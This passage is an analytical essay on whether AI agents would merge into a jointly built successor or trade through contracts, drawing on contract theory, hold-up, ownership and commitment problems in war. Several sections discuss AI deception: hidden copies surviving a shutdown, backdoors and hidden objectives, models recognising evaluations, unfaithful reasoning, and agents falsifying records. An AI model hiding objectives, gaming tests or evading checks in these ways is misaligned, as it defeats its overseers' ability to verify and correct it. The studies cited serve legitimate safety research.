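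Joint construction avoids this trick because it doesn't rely on Bob's account of his old code. He could still try to deceive Alice by proposing a design for the new machine that looks fair to her but contains a flaw only he understands. Inspecting the design protects her only if she is good enough to find such flaws. Two AIs of similar ability may be able to check each other's contributions. An AI that is much less capable than its partner has more reason to prefer small trades, where it can lose only a little before it notices that it is being cheated.

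The critic who doubted that AIs could write down their utility functions also observed that people have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a government after breaking an agreement. Software that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and keep running elsewhere. This raises *k* in the formula, because a contract is worth less if the threat of punishment no longer deters. It should also make merging more attractive, since nobody needs to threaten a successor that already has the agreed goals.

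But copying also complicates the merger. Bob could shut down in front of Alice while a copy of him survives on a server she doesn't know about. If the successor held all of Bob's assets, the copy would be less dangerous than the old Bob, but it might still remember his passwords or know weaknesses in the successor's design. Searching for copies would add to *F*, and Alice could never be certain she had found them all.

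### How well anyone can check the goals of current systems

Verifying that a machine runs a particular model is the easier half of the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a document on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes features of modern processors and some AI chips that can prove to a distant party that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model has been loaded. The proof depends on the hardware, so anyone relying on it has to trust the company that designed and made the chip. Anthropic has also committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs, so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights. Tools like these could replace some of the physical supervision in Freeman's procedure.

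Proving where a set of weights came from is harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes that training is generally not reproducible, so an auditor can't be sure that a given set of inputs produced the weights. It adds that the weights can conceal backdoors, and that a provider can design a model to do well on particular tests and behave differently in use. Two AIs that supervised the training together would know what inputs were used, but they would still have to find out how the resulting model behaves.

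*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can uncover a language model's hidden objective. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score models during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams that found it had access to the weights and the training data, and their methods included interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

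This is encouraging for joint construction, because the supervisors of a successor would have the kind of access that the three successful teams had. However, those teams succeeded by finding one objective that the researchers had planted in one model. Alice and Bob would need to establish that their successor has no unwanted objective at all, which no search of this kind can do.

Behavioural tests have another weakness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction, then tested them in a wide range of situations the training had not covered. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

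The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situations as tests. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A joint successor would face the same kind of test when passing it mattered most. If it had some other goal and understood its position, it would have every reason to behave well until the originals had shut down.

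Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what determines its answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) put hints about the correct answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Written reasoning can therefore leave out something that changed the answer, even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. The experiment used models from early 2025 and questions that didn't require much reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to later systems or harder tasks.

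An unreliable check raises the cost of merging. Suppose a successor has probability *p* of passing the check but pursuing something else, in which case Alice and Bob would lose 1,000. This adds 1,000*p* to the cost of merging. If the merger otherwise costs 10 and the threshold is 30, merging is worthwhile only if *p* is below 2%. None of the 2025 studies justifies that much confidence about the goals of a large neural network, so the premise that one verification is enough does not yet hold for such systems. Better methods could make it true, and the AIs themselves might develop them.

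### Agents built to keep contracts

Better verification would not necessarily favour merging, however. If Alice and Bob could verify a joint successor, they could use the same methods to verify that each had become an agent that keeps its contracts. A reader replying to Dai's 2009 proposal suggested that each AI have itself rebuilt under the other's supervision, keeping its goals but adding a protocol that makes its agreements binding. The two could then trade without courts or penalties, and each would still exist.

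This changes the comparison, because trade now has a one-off cost as well. Let *G* be the cost of building and checking the two contract-keepers, and let *k*′ be what a period of trading costs once enforcement is free. Merging is cheaper than trading through contract-keepers when

*F* − *G* < (*k*′ − *m*)/(1 − *d*)

Suppose enforcement accounted for 1.4 of the original cost of 2, so that *k*′ is 0.6, and keep *m* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.95. The threshold on the right-hand side falls from 30 to 0.1/0.05 = 2. If a merger costs 12 and a pair of contract-keepers costs 9, the difference of 3 exceeds the threshold, so Alice and Bob should stay separate. Their total costs would be 21 as contract-keepers and 22 as a merged agent, compared with 40 under ordinary contracts, so almost all of the apparent benefit of merging came from verification.

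It is unclear whether a contract-keeper or a merged successor is easier to verify. To trust Alice as a contract-keeper, Bob needs to know only that she will never break an agreement to get what she wants, which seems a narrower question than what all her goals are. But if her goals conflict with his, she has a standing reason to look for loopholes, and he has to be sure that the protocol rules them out. A successor that really has the agreed goals has no such reason, but Alice and Bob need to be right about all of its goals.

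Dai replied that a single machine is simpler to think about. With two rebuilt agents, it is harder to see how to make the handover safe, and the agents have to solve distributed-systems problems such as recognising which machines are on their side and keeping them in agreement. He thought the agents could work out these details themselves, so he was not claiming that merging allowed cooperation that separate agents couldn't achieve.

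Merging keeps an advantage when there are many agents. If ten agents each want to verify that the other nine will keep their contracts, they need 90 checks in total. They need only ten if they build one successor, because each agent checks the same machine once. The gap would be smaller if they trusted a common inspector or all installed an identical protocol, but they would still have ten machines to examine.

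A merged agent also avoids the bargaining that remains in *k*′. Contract-keepers honour their agreements but have different goals, so they have to negotiate again whenever an opportunity arises that their existing contracts don't cover. They could avoid this only with a contract that covered every situation, which would effectively make them a merged agent. Under a less complete contract, Alice can keep every promise and still use her resources against Bob's interests in situations the contract doesn't cover.

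## Gaps in contracts and repeated renegotiation

How much two agents lose from gaps in their contract depends on how many gaps there are and on what each agent does beforehand because it expects to bargain over them.

### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts fall far short of this. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance what "pure" should mean. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn but costs the mine less to produce, and the contract may well allow the mine to supply it.

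Other gaps concern facts that both parties can see but no court can check. American governments sign long contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and much else. Hart and two colleagues argued in 1997 that these contracts leave large gaps about the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards. Officials might know that the guards were bad at their jobs but be unable to prove a breach.

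When the parties reach a gap, they can renegotiate. The mine can agree to supply low-ash coal if the plant pays more for it. If both sides know the facts and bargaining costs nothing, they should reach an efficient agreement, as the Coase theorem predicts. Even then, each side may waste resources preparing for the bargaining.

### Investments that pay off with only one partner

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the danger of renegotiation is greatest when someone has made a relationship-specific investment, one that is worth much less in any other use. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) summarises his view, an investor may refuse to make one for an independent trading partner because the partner could take much of the return in later bargaining.

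Building Hart's power plant next to the mine is an investment of this kind. Once the plant is built, bringing coal from elsewhere may be very expensive, so the mine's owners can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, which is called hold-up. The plant's owners can foresee hold-up even if they can't foresee that ash will be the issue. They may therefore build halfway between several mines instead, and pay more for transport every year to avoid depending on one supplier.

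To see how large the loss can be, suppose Alice can adapt her systems to work with Bob's. Adapting them by an amount *x* costs her *x*² and creates a joint value of 12*x* if the two then work together. At the margin, another unit adds 12 to the value and 2*x* to the cost, so the best investment is where 2*x* = 12, or *x* = 6. This creates a value of 72 at a cost of 36, leaving a surplus of 36.

Suppose also that no enforcer can measure *x* or the value it creates. Alice and Bob have to divide the value after she has paid for the work. She can't recover the cost by walking away, so it has no effect on the bargaining, and they split the 12*x* equally. Alice gets 6*x* and pays the whole cost of *x*². She does best by investing 3, which creates a value of 36 at a cost of 9. The surplus falls to 27, of which Alice gets 9 and Bob gets 18.

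Bob has not broken an agreement or lied, so the contract-keeping protocols of the previous section would not help. Both agents would be better off if Alice invested 6 and Bob let her keep more of the value, but a promise to do this would depend on something no enforcer can measure.

Some contracts could solve the problem without anyone having to measure anything. For example, Alice and Bob could agree that she will make a final offer, which he can only accept or reject. She could then keep almost all of the 12*x*, so she would invest 6. Bob would want payment in advance. If she paid him 22.5, she would end up with 13.5, and both would do better than under ordinary renegotiation. Hart knows of few contracts that allocate bargaining power like this. Such a contract also works only if Alice is the only one who invests. If Bob could invest too, he would have no reason to, because Alice would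 take the return.

### What ownership changes

Williamson proposed bringing both sides of the deal into one firm. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why this should help. If a company buys its supplier, the supplier's former owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before. Grossman and Hart assumed that the purchase reveals no new information and makes no contract term easier to write. In their theory, it changes only who decides matters the contract doesn't cover.

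Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher that hires a printer to print a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as having such residual control rights. A printer that owns the press can get a better price for the extra run by threatening to refuse it. If the publisher owned the press, the printer would have less to bargain with.

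Hart and the economist John Moore extended the theory to many people and assets in 1990. Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* explains the basic version, in which each side gets what it could earn alone plus half of what the two gain by agreeing.

Suppose Alice owns an asset with which she could earn 4*x* without Bob. If they agree, they gain a further 8*x* and she gets half of it, which brings her total to 8*x*. She now invests 4, which creates a value of 48 at a cost of 16. The surplus is 32, and each of them gets 16. Without the asset she got 9 and Bob got 18, so owning it is worth 7 to her and costs him 2. If Bob owned the asset at the start, selling it to her at any price between 2 and 7 would make them both better off.

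Alice still invests less than 6, because part of her return depends on Bob's agreement. She invests as much as she does partly because a larger *x* improves her position if the talks fail, even though she expects them to succeed.

The result depends on how agents bargain. Moore notes that the economists David de Meza and Ben Lockwood replaced the equal division of gains with a different bargaining game and found that the predictions could change radically. In one common alternative, an outside opportunity matters only if it pays more than the agent would otherwise get. Alice can earn 4*x* alone, but an equal split already gives her 6*x*, so Bob can ignore any threat to leave. She would therefore invest 3 whether or not she owned the asset.

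### When both sides invest

Ownership gives one agent a stronger reason to invest, but it can weaken the other's. Suppose Bob can also invest an amount *y*, at a cost of *y*², which adds 12*y* to the joint value. Working alone, an agent that owns both of the two assets can earn 6 for each unit it has invested, and an agent that owns neither earns nothing. An agent that owns one can earn 4 per unit alone if the asset is useful by itself, and nothing if it isn't. With the same bargaining as before, the results are as follows.

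| Who owns the assets | Alice invests | Bob invests | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each, and each is useful by itself | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| One each, and neither is useful without the other | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Alice owns both | 4.5 | 3 | 60.75 |
| A joint successor owns both | 6 | 6 | 72 |

If each asset is useful by itself, the agents should own one each. Alice would invest slightly more if she owned both, but Bob would cut his investment by more than that. If neither asset is useful without the other, common ownership is better, because owning only one protects neither agent. Moore lists both results among the theory's main predictions and regards the first as an argument for markets as much as for firms.

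Common ownership therefore moves the distortion from one agent to the other. Hart describes the same effect at the coal mine. If the power plant's owner buys the mine, they can build next door without fearing demands from a separate mine owner. However, the mine's manager now needs the plant owner's permission to try a new idea, and the owner can demand a share of the gains in return. The manager then has less reason to come up with ideas than when she owned the mine.

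Grossman and Hart argue that Alice can't avoid this cost by buying Bob's asset and promising to interfere only when that would benefit them both, because such a promise can't be made binding. Residual rights are powers over matters that nobody could specify in advance, so no contract can spell out when Alice may use them.

Value fusion removes the distortion because nobody is left to bargain with. A joint successor pays the whole cost of each investment and receives the whole value, so it invests 6 on each side and gets the full surplus of 72. Companies can't do this because, as Moore puts it, people's skills and knowledge belong to them inalienably. Buying the mine would help little if its manager were irreplaceable, since she could demand a huge pay rise for producing low-ash coal. AI may weaken this limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that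 AI can turn some local know-how into information that a central owner can hold.

The agents have to merge before they invest. If Alice must adapt her systems before they agree on the merger, she will negotiate the bargaining weights after investing. Bob can then hold out for half of the value, as in any other talks, and if she expects this, she will again invest only 3.

The successor's goals also have to cover the events that the contract would have missed. A utility function that ranks every possible outcome does this by definition, but developers don't know how to give an AI such a function. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's rewards to writing an incomplete contract, since in both cases someone tries to describe in advance what they will want and leaves things out. If Alice and Bob trained their successor on an incomplete description of what they wanted, its goals would have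 the same gaps, and the two of them would no longer be there to renegotiate.

### When renegotiation itself fails

The example assumes that Alice and Bob always end up with an efficient deal. Moore thinks this assumption hides a bigger problem, since renegotiation often seems to fail in practice. He describes a simpler model, also by Grossman and Hart, in which the parties make no investments and can't renegotiate.

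Suppose Alice may sell Bob a component, and their contract fixes the price at 50. Neither knows in advance what the component will cost her to make or what it will be worth to him. If both have to consent, they trade only when it costs her less than 50 and is worth more than 50 to him. If it costs 30 and is worth 45, they miss a gain of 15, because Bob won't pay 50.

The contract could give one of them control instead. If Bob can insist on delivery, he will whenever the component is worth more than 50 to him. He would insist even if it was worth 60 and cost Alice 80, which would lose them 20 between them. If Alice can insist on selling, she will whenever the component costs her less than 50, even if Bob has no use for it. Which arrangement is best depends on the range of likely costs and values, and each sometimes leads to the wrong decision. A joint successor would compare the cost with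 the value and make the component only if the value was higher.

This is closer to Dai's original complaint that hidden information makes trading parties miss good deals. It also makes merging useful to agents that never make a relationship-specific investment, provided the successor knows both the cost and the value.

### Contracts about payoffs

Perhaps a cleverer contract could close these gaps. Hart explains how one might establish a fact that both parties know but no court can check. Suppose the contract pays the mine's manager more if her costs are higher, and she and the power plant both know what low-ash coal costs her to produce. The contract could include the following procedure:

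1. The manager reports her cost. If the plant accepts the report, it pays her the amount the contract sets for that cost.
2. If the plant rejects the report, it names a different cost, and the manager pays a large fine to a third party.
3. The manager then decides whether to supply the coal at a price halfway between the two figures.
4. If she supplies it, the plant receives her fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of the same size to the third party.

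Suppose the manager's true cost is 10 but she reports 14. The plant names 10, which sets the price halfway between the two, at 12. She can't recover the fine she has already paid, so she gains 2 by supplying the coal, and doing so shows that she lied. If her true cost were 14, she would lose 2 by supplying at 12, so she would refuse and the plant would be fined for its false accusation. The manager therefore does best to report honestly, and the plant does best to accept an honest report. If both reason this way, nobody pays a fine.

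Alice and Bob could use a similar procedure to establish the value of her investment. Their contract could then give her all of 12*x* in return for a fixed payment of 22.5 to Bob. She would invest 6 and end up with 13.5. If Bob also invested, the contract could credit each with the value of their own contribution, and they would reach the same total of 72 as a joint successor would.

The procedure comes from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who drew on earlier work. Their 1999 paper, *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, extends the idea to events that nobody can describe in advance. They argue that the parties care about such an event only for its effect on their payoffs, so a contract can describe the possible payoffs and leave the physical details until later. An article on VoxEU gives the example of a contract for any event that makes a relationship worth 12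 to one party and 10 to the other. The parties can agree beforehand how to divide the 22, whatever the event turns out to be.

For this to work, the parties must be able to estimate how likely each set of payoffs is. Maskin and Tirole point out that theories of hold-up already assume this, because Alice can't choose the best *x* without forecasting what it will earn her. They conclude that, in the models economists usually study, the difficulty of describing events doesn't reduce what a contract can achieve as long as the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If the parties are at least slightly averse to risk, the result holds even when they can renegotiate.

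Renegotiation matters because the procedure relies on threats that would hurt both sides. If the plant and the manager had to pay fines to an outsider, both might prefer to cancel the contract and write a new one. If each expects this, neither will take the threats seriously. Hart and Moore, and separately the economist Ilya Segal, showed in 1999 that ownership matters again if neither party minds risk, they can't use a third party and they can always renegotiate. Hart says he isn't comfortable with such strong assumptions.

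Hart's main reason for doubt was that he knew of no real contract that used a procedure of this kind, 18 years after Maskin and Tirole published their paper. He didn't blame judges for failing to understand such contracts, because he thought enough clever judges would have learned to enforce them if they were useful. He concluded that the parties are not fully rational. In his later theories, as VoxEU describes them, people who don't get what they thought the contract entitled them to feel cheated and put in less effort.

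If this explains why companies exist, evidence about companies is less informative about AI agents, because software need not hold a grudge when a negotiation goes badly. It might also easily follow procedures that people find too complicated.

### Whether AI agents could refuse to renegotiate

Maskin and Tirole thought that rational parties could in principle commit themselves not to renegotiate. AI agents might be better able to do this than people. Alice and Bob could each run a program that carries out the contract and rejects any proposal to change it, and they could verify these programs while building them, as in the previous section. If AI agents can make this commitment, they can avoid hold-up without merging.

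Banning amendments to the contract would not be enough to prevent renegotiation, because Alice and Bob could leave the old contract in force and sign a new one that reverses its effects. For example, Bob could agree to refund whatever the first contract makes Alice pay. Their programs would have to recognise and reject every such deal while still allowing them to do new business together. The programs would also have to stop other agents from making such deals on Alice and Bob's behalf.

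The commitment would be dangerous if the agents made mistakes. In the coal example, both sides have to know the true cost, and each has to know that the other knows it. Hart cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues which found that such mechanisms can fail if this shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect. If Alice and Bob estimated the value of her work differently, they could end up paying large fines that neither wanted and that their programs would prevent them from cancelling. People can usually repair a contract that goes wrong like this.

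The procedure also can't reveal what only one agent knows. If Bob has no idea what Alice's work is worth, he has no basis for challenging her report. Hart notes that economists have designed other mechanisms for private information, which work if the parties had the same information when they signed. He doesn't see those in real contracts either.

The case for merging is therefore strongest for agents that can verify a successor but can't verify a commitment not to renegotiate a contract. It is not obvious why any agents would be in that position, since both tasks require checking what a new program will do. Verifying the commitment seems the narrower task, but the commitment is hard to define.

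### When future dealings are enough

Agents can also fill gaps in a contract with informal promises. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines a relational contract as an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future relationship. Such an agreement can depend on facts that only the parties can observe, or on outcomes that would be too costly to describe beforehand. The paper cites a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered.

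Suppose Alice and Bob face the same investment problem every period, and Alice doesn't own the asset. Bob promises that if she invests 6, he will let her keep 49.5 of the 72 in value. After paying her costs, she would have 13.5 and he would have 22.5, each 4.5 more than under hold-up.

Once she has invested, Bob could insist on an equal split instead. He would then get 36, which is 13.5 more than he promised to take. But Alice would stop trusting him and invest only 3 in later periods, so he would get 18 each time instead of 22.5. As before, let a gain one period later count *d* times as much. Bob keeps his promise if

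13.5 ≤ 4.5 × *d*/(1 − *d*)

This holds when *d* is at least 0.75. At 0.95, his future losses would be worth 85.5, so he would keep the promise. At 0.7, they would be worth only 10.5, so he would break it.

If Alice owns the asset that lets her earn 4*x* alone, Bob gains less by breaking his promise, because she has a better position in the bargaining that follows. But he also loses less in future, because she would go on investing 4 after the breakdown. If they again divide the gains from trust equally, his gain from breaking the promise falls from 13.5 to 6 and his loss per period falls from 4.5 to 2. Both fall in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.75.

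The two effects cancel here because the values rise in proportion to the investment, while its cost rises with the square of the investment. Baker and colleagues show that, in general, ownership changes how tempting it is to break an informal agreement, and so which agreements can last. In their model, a producer makes a good that a buyer wants but that also has an alternative use. If the buyer owns the asset used to make the good, he can refuse to pay a promised bonus and keep the good anyway. If the producer owns the asset, he has to buy the good from her, which gives her some protection. But she then has a reason to put effort into making the good more valuable elsewhere, only to strengthen her bargaining position.

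Baker and colleagues also found that a good fallback can prevent cooperation. Parties have less reason to keep an informal agreement, even one that is better for them than the ordinary market, if they can still do reasonably well in that market after one of them breaks it. Lower trading costs among AI agents might therefore undermine some informal agreements, because an agent that broke one could easily find new partners.

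It is unclear how well AI agents could sustain such relationships. Hadfield and Koh note that people fill the gaps in informal contracts with shared norms and usually pay each other with money, while developers generally train AI agents for narrow goals, and the agents would need some equivalent of money or shared records. Records help because future partners can see when an agent has broken a promise and avoid that agent. An agent that could erase or falsify its record would escape this penalty.

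A joint successor doesn't need reputation to protect its investment, so it can invest 6 even if the opportunity never comes up again. Merging therefore adds the most value when the investment is large, the agents can't write a formal contract that covers it, and their relationship is likely to be short. But a short relationship also gives them less time to recover the one-off cost of merging.

### Evidence from companies

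The best-known example of hold-up involves General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. In 1919 they signed a ten-year supply contract and General Motors bought 60% of Fisher's shares, then the rest in 1926. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher had exploited the contract when demand for closed cars grew unexpectedly. The price covered Fisher's costs plus a margin, and in their account Fisher used inefficient methods and refused to build plants near those of General Motors.

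Coase disputed this in 2000, as did Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber. All three went back to the historical records and found a cooperative relationship with little sign of hold-up. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber thought General Motors merged with Fisher to coordinate production better, secure its supply and gain the Fisher brothers as executives. Klein has defended his account, but the dispute makes the case weak evidence for the theory. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy uses the same two companies to illustrate that it matters who owns the merged company, because the owner can hold up the other firm's managers and workers.

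Studies of many transactions provide better evidence. In 1982 Kirk Monteverde and David Teece examined 133 car components at General Motors and Ford. They used the engineering effort needed to develop each component to estimate how much specialised knowledge its supplier would gain. The two companies were more likely to make a component themselves if it required more engineering. This fits Williamson's theory, because a supplier with unique knowledge is hard to replace.

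Companies can also respond to the danger of hold-up by signing longer contracts. In 1987 Paul Joskow studied nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. The parties committed for longer when relationship-specific investments were more important, as when a plant stood next to the mine. Hart, whose own example uses such plants, notes that these relationships can last for decades. Joskow's findings support the claim that repeated bargaining is costly in these cases, but they also show that firms can avoid much of it without merging.

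In 2007, Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade surveyed the evidence on vertical integration, where a company owns successive stages of production. Across dozens of studies, they found considerable support for Williamson's prediction that companies integrate more when investments are specific to a relationship. They found far fewer direct tests of the property-rights theory, which is harder to test because it depends on how much each side's investment responds to ownership, and researchers can rarely measure that.

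A 2004 study of long-haul trucking by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, described by VoxEU, offers a more direct test. It looked at what happened when on-board computers made it possible to monitor how people drove. Before the computers, a company that owned a truck had trouble controlling how roughly the driver treated it. A driver who owned the truck would take care of it, but no contract could make the company's dispatcher work hard to keep it full. The computers solved only the first problem, so the theory predicts that ownership should move to the companies, and it did.

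The computers made one side's behaviour easier to put in a contract, which led to more common ownership. This conflicts with the idea that better monitoring favours separate agents. Easier verification among AI agents could likewise favour merging if it covered only some of the things that matter.

All of these studies compare separate companies with common ownership, and none can test value fusion. They show that people change who owns what to reduce these problems, but they don't measure how much of the loss remains, which is the part a joint successor could recover. Companies that fear hold-up may also never invest, in which case no transaction appears in the data.

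### Whether AI can write more complete contracts

AI could reduce the advantage of merging by making contracts easier to write. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) considers this using a theory by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, which distinguishes the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving later that someone has broken it. They find that even tiny writing costs make it best to leave a contract incomplete, but the cost of proof doesn't have this effect, however large.

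Rinehart explains the result with a contract that defines ten levels of performance. To add an eleventh, the parties have to write rules that distinguish it from the existing levels. The number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, so ten levels make 45 pairs to tell apart and 20 levels make 190. Each extra level also adds less benefit, because it affects only a narrow range of cases. Eventually, another level costs more to write than it is worth. The cost of proof doesn't grow this way, because the parties pay only to establish what actually happened.

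Language models can already draft contracts and suggest unusual situations to cover, so Rinehart expects them to reduce writing costs and make contracts more precise. But on this theory, some gaps would remain unless writing cost nothing. He adds that computational limits may prevent contracts from listing every situation, and that an AI's data logs or explanations may not meet a court's standard of proof. American states also allow only lawyers to draft legal documents for others, and he suspects that courts would reject a contract negotiated by two AI agents.

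The legal obstacles matter less to agents that enforce their own agreements, but the problem of evidence remains. Even a contract that lists a million situations may not help Alice if nobody can measure how well she adapted her systems to Bob's. AI might make her work measurable in some fields, for instance if an independent program could test both systems and report the gain in performance.

AI may also create new relationships in which hold-up is possible. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, consider AI orchestrators, which divide a user's request among tools from different suppliers. An orchestrator makes it cheaper to combine the work of separate firms, which should favour trade. But a supplier that adapts its product to how one orchestrator ranks and chooses tools has made a relationship-specific investment, and the orchestrator's owner can later take part of the return.

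Hydari and Muzaffar argue that cheap assembly is also not enough where someone has to answer for the result, as in auditing or medical decisions. If checking an AI's output is expensive, or responsibility for it can't pass to another firm, the organisation will keep the evidence, review and final approval under its own control, though it may still buy simpler tasks from outside. Their theory, which they illustrate with cases but have not tested on data, suggests that AI could divide production among more firms while leaving the parts that are hardest to verify under common ownership.

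## Promises that fail when power shifts

Even a contract with no gaps is worth little if nobody can enforce it. In the 2019 discussion of how AIs might coordinate, Dai gave the example of two countries, A and B. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. Each would have the same chance of winning as in the war and would save $1 trillion.

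But if B wins the roll, A still has the stronger army and can attack anyway. That raises B's chance of being taken over to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it does better to refuse the die roll and fight at once. B could instead surrender in return for compensation for giving up its one-in-ten chance of staying independent, but A could take the compensation back once it ruled B.

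This is a commitment problem: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

### Deals that both sides prefer to war

The die roll illustrates a general result. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats war as a lottery that costs money to enter. If both sides know the odds, they would prefer a free lottery with the same odds, even when they are fighting over something they can't divide. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a territory and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 40% of the territory's original value to each side, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

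Powell compares the coin toss to binding arbitration. Two companies in a dispute would rather pay an arbitrator than go to court if their chances of winning are about the same either way, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell likens the puzzle of why wars happen to an older puzzle in economics, why strikes happen, since wars and strikes both destroy some of what the two sides are arguing over.

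Surprise attacks are one case where no promise can hold. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

Suppose two sides must divide something worth 100. Each has a 0.7 probability of winning all of it by attacking first, and each loses 10 if they fight. Attacking first is worth 60 on average, so each side needs at least 60 to stay peaceful, but they have only 100 to divide. If both attacked at once with even chances, each could expect only 40. Both would do better with an equal split, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it.

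### A war over a future bargain

A gradual change in strength can cause the same failure even when striking first gives no advantage. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for a resource that is worth 20 now and 180 later. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Alice is growing stronger, so Bob would win with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 later.

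If Bob fights now, he expects 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90, and so does Alice. If he waits, he can get at most the 20 available now plus whatever Alice concedes later. Alice could then expect 0.9 × 180 − 10 = 152 from a war, so she would concede at most 28 of the remaining 180. Waiting is therefore worth at most 48 to Bob.

| | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 90 | 90 |
| Waiting, then bargaining | At least 152 | At most 48 |
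| Binding equal split | 100 | 100 |

Bob fights, even though both would do better under any binding split that gave each of them more than 90. Alice can promise him 100, but she would have to hand over most of it after she had become strong enough to refuse. Fearon emphasises that a declining state in Bob's position fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's aims and strength.

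Powell's general condition is that such wars happen when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting increases, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. Here, Alice's amount rises by 62, from 90 to 152, and avoiding war saves only 20.

A slower shift would be less dangerous. If Bob's chance of winning fell only to one third, Alice could secure 110 later and would concede up to 70. Together with the 20 he could have now, that would give Bob up to 90 by waiting, the same as he would get from war. The timing of the benefits also matters. If the resource were worth 100 now and 100 later, Alice could give Bob more than 90 immediately, and he would not need to trust her.

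A long future helped people keep their promises in the informal agreements of the previous section, but it can have the opposite effect when power is shifting. The political scientist Tingley finds that war becomes more likely as continued interaction becomes more likely, because the side that expects to weaken has more to lose by waiting. Suppose the later 180 may never arrive. If the chance that it arrives is below about 32%, Bob can do better by taking the 20 now and keeping the peace. Above that, he prefers to fight.

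### How merging makes the split binding

Alice and Bob could avoid the war by merging before the balance shifts. Their joint successor, with its weights already fixed, would hold the resource and everything they could fight with. When the 180 arrived, there would be no separate Alice to use her strength to demand more.

If Alice and Bob value the resource in the same way, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, a successor that weights them equally divides the 200 equally. If every unit is worth the same to them, no fixed weights guarantee an equal split, so they need a lottery, as Dai's paperclip and staple makers do.

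The successor has to hold that lottery after Alice and Bob have both handed over their resources. If they toss a coin while both are still armed, the loser can refuse to build the successor, just as country A could ignore the die.

The merger must also include whatever is making Alice stronger. If she gives up her army but keeps a factory that will later build a better army, she can eventually attack the successor, so Bob has the same reason as before to fight now.

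Alice and Bob have other remedies besides merging. A third party stronger than both of them could enforce the split. Alice could also give up some of her growing strength, for example by sharing new weapons with Bob so that his chance of winning stayed above one third. Fearon argues that a rising state may gain from doing this because it avoids being attacked. He offers the same explanation for the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

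Bob might instead commit himself to fighting later if Alice demanded too much. In this example, that wouldn't be enough, because it could raise what he gets later from 8, the value of fighting at that point, to at most 28. Alice would rather fight than concede more. The contract-keeping agents described earlier would do better, because Alice could have herself rebuilt so that she would give Bob his 100 even after she became stronger. If she can prove she has done this, neither of them has to disappear.

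Merging can also save resources when nobody would go to war. Powell notes that deterring an attack takes resources in every period, and that a state may fight to remove a threat if deterring it forever would take more resources than fighting. If Alice and Bob each spend 2 per period on defence forever, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period, their combined spending has a present value of 80. A joint successor doesn't need to defend itself against its own halves, though it might still need weapons against outsiders.

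### Rulers who can't bind themselves

Commitment problems also arise inside countries that have courts. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks why governments keep policies that make their countries poorer. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, powerful groups would agree to the policies that produce the most and take a share of the gains. Acemoglu argues that such deals often fail because the state enforces most contracts, and no outside party can enforce a contract against the people who control the state.

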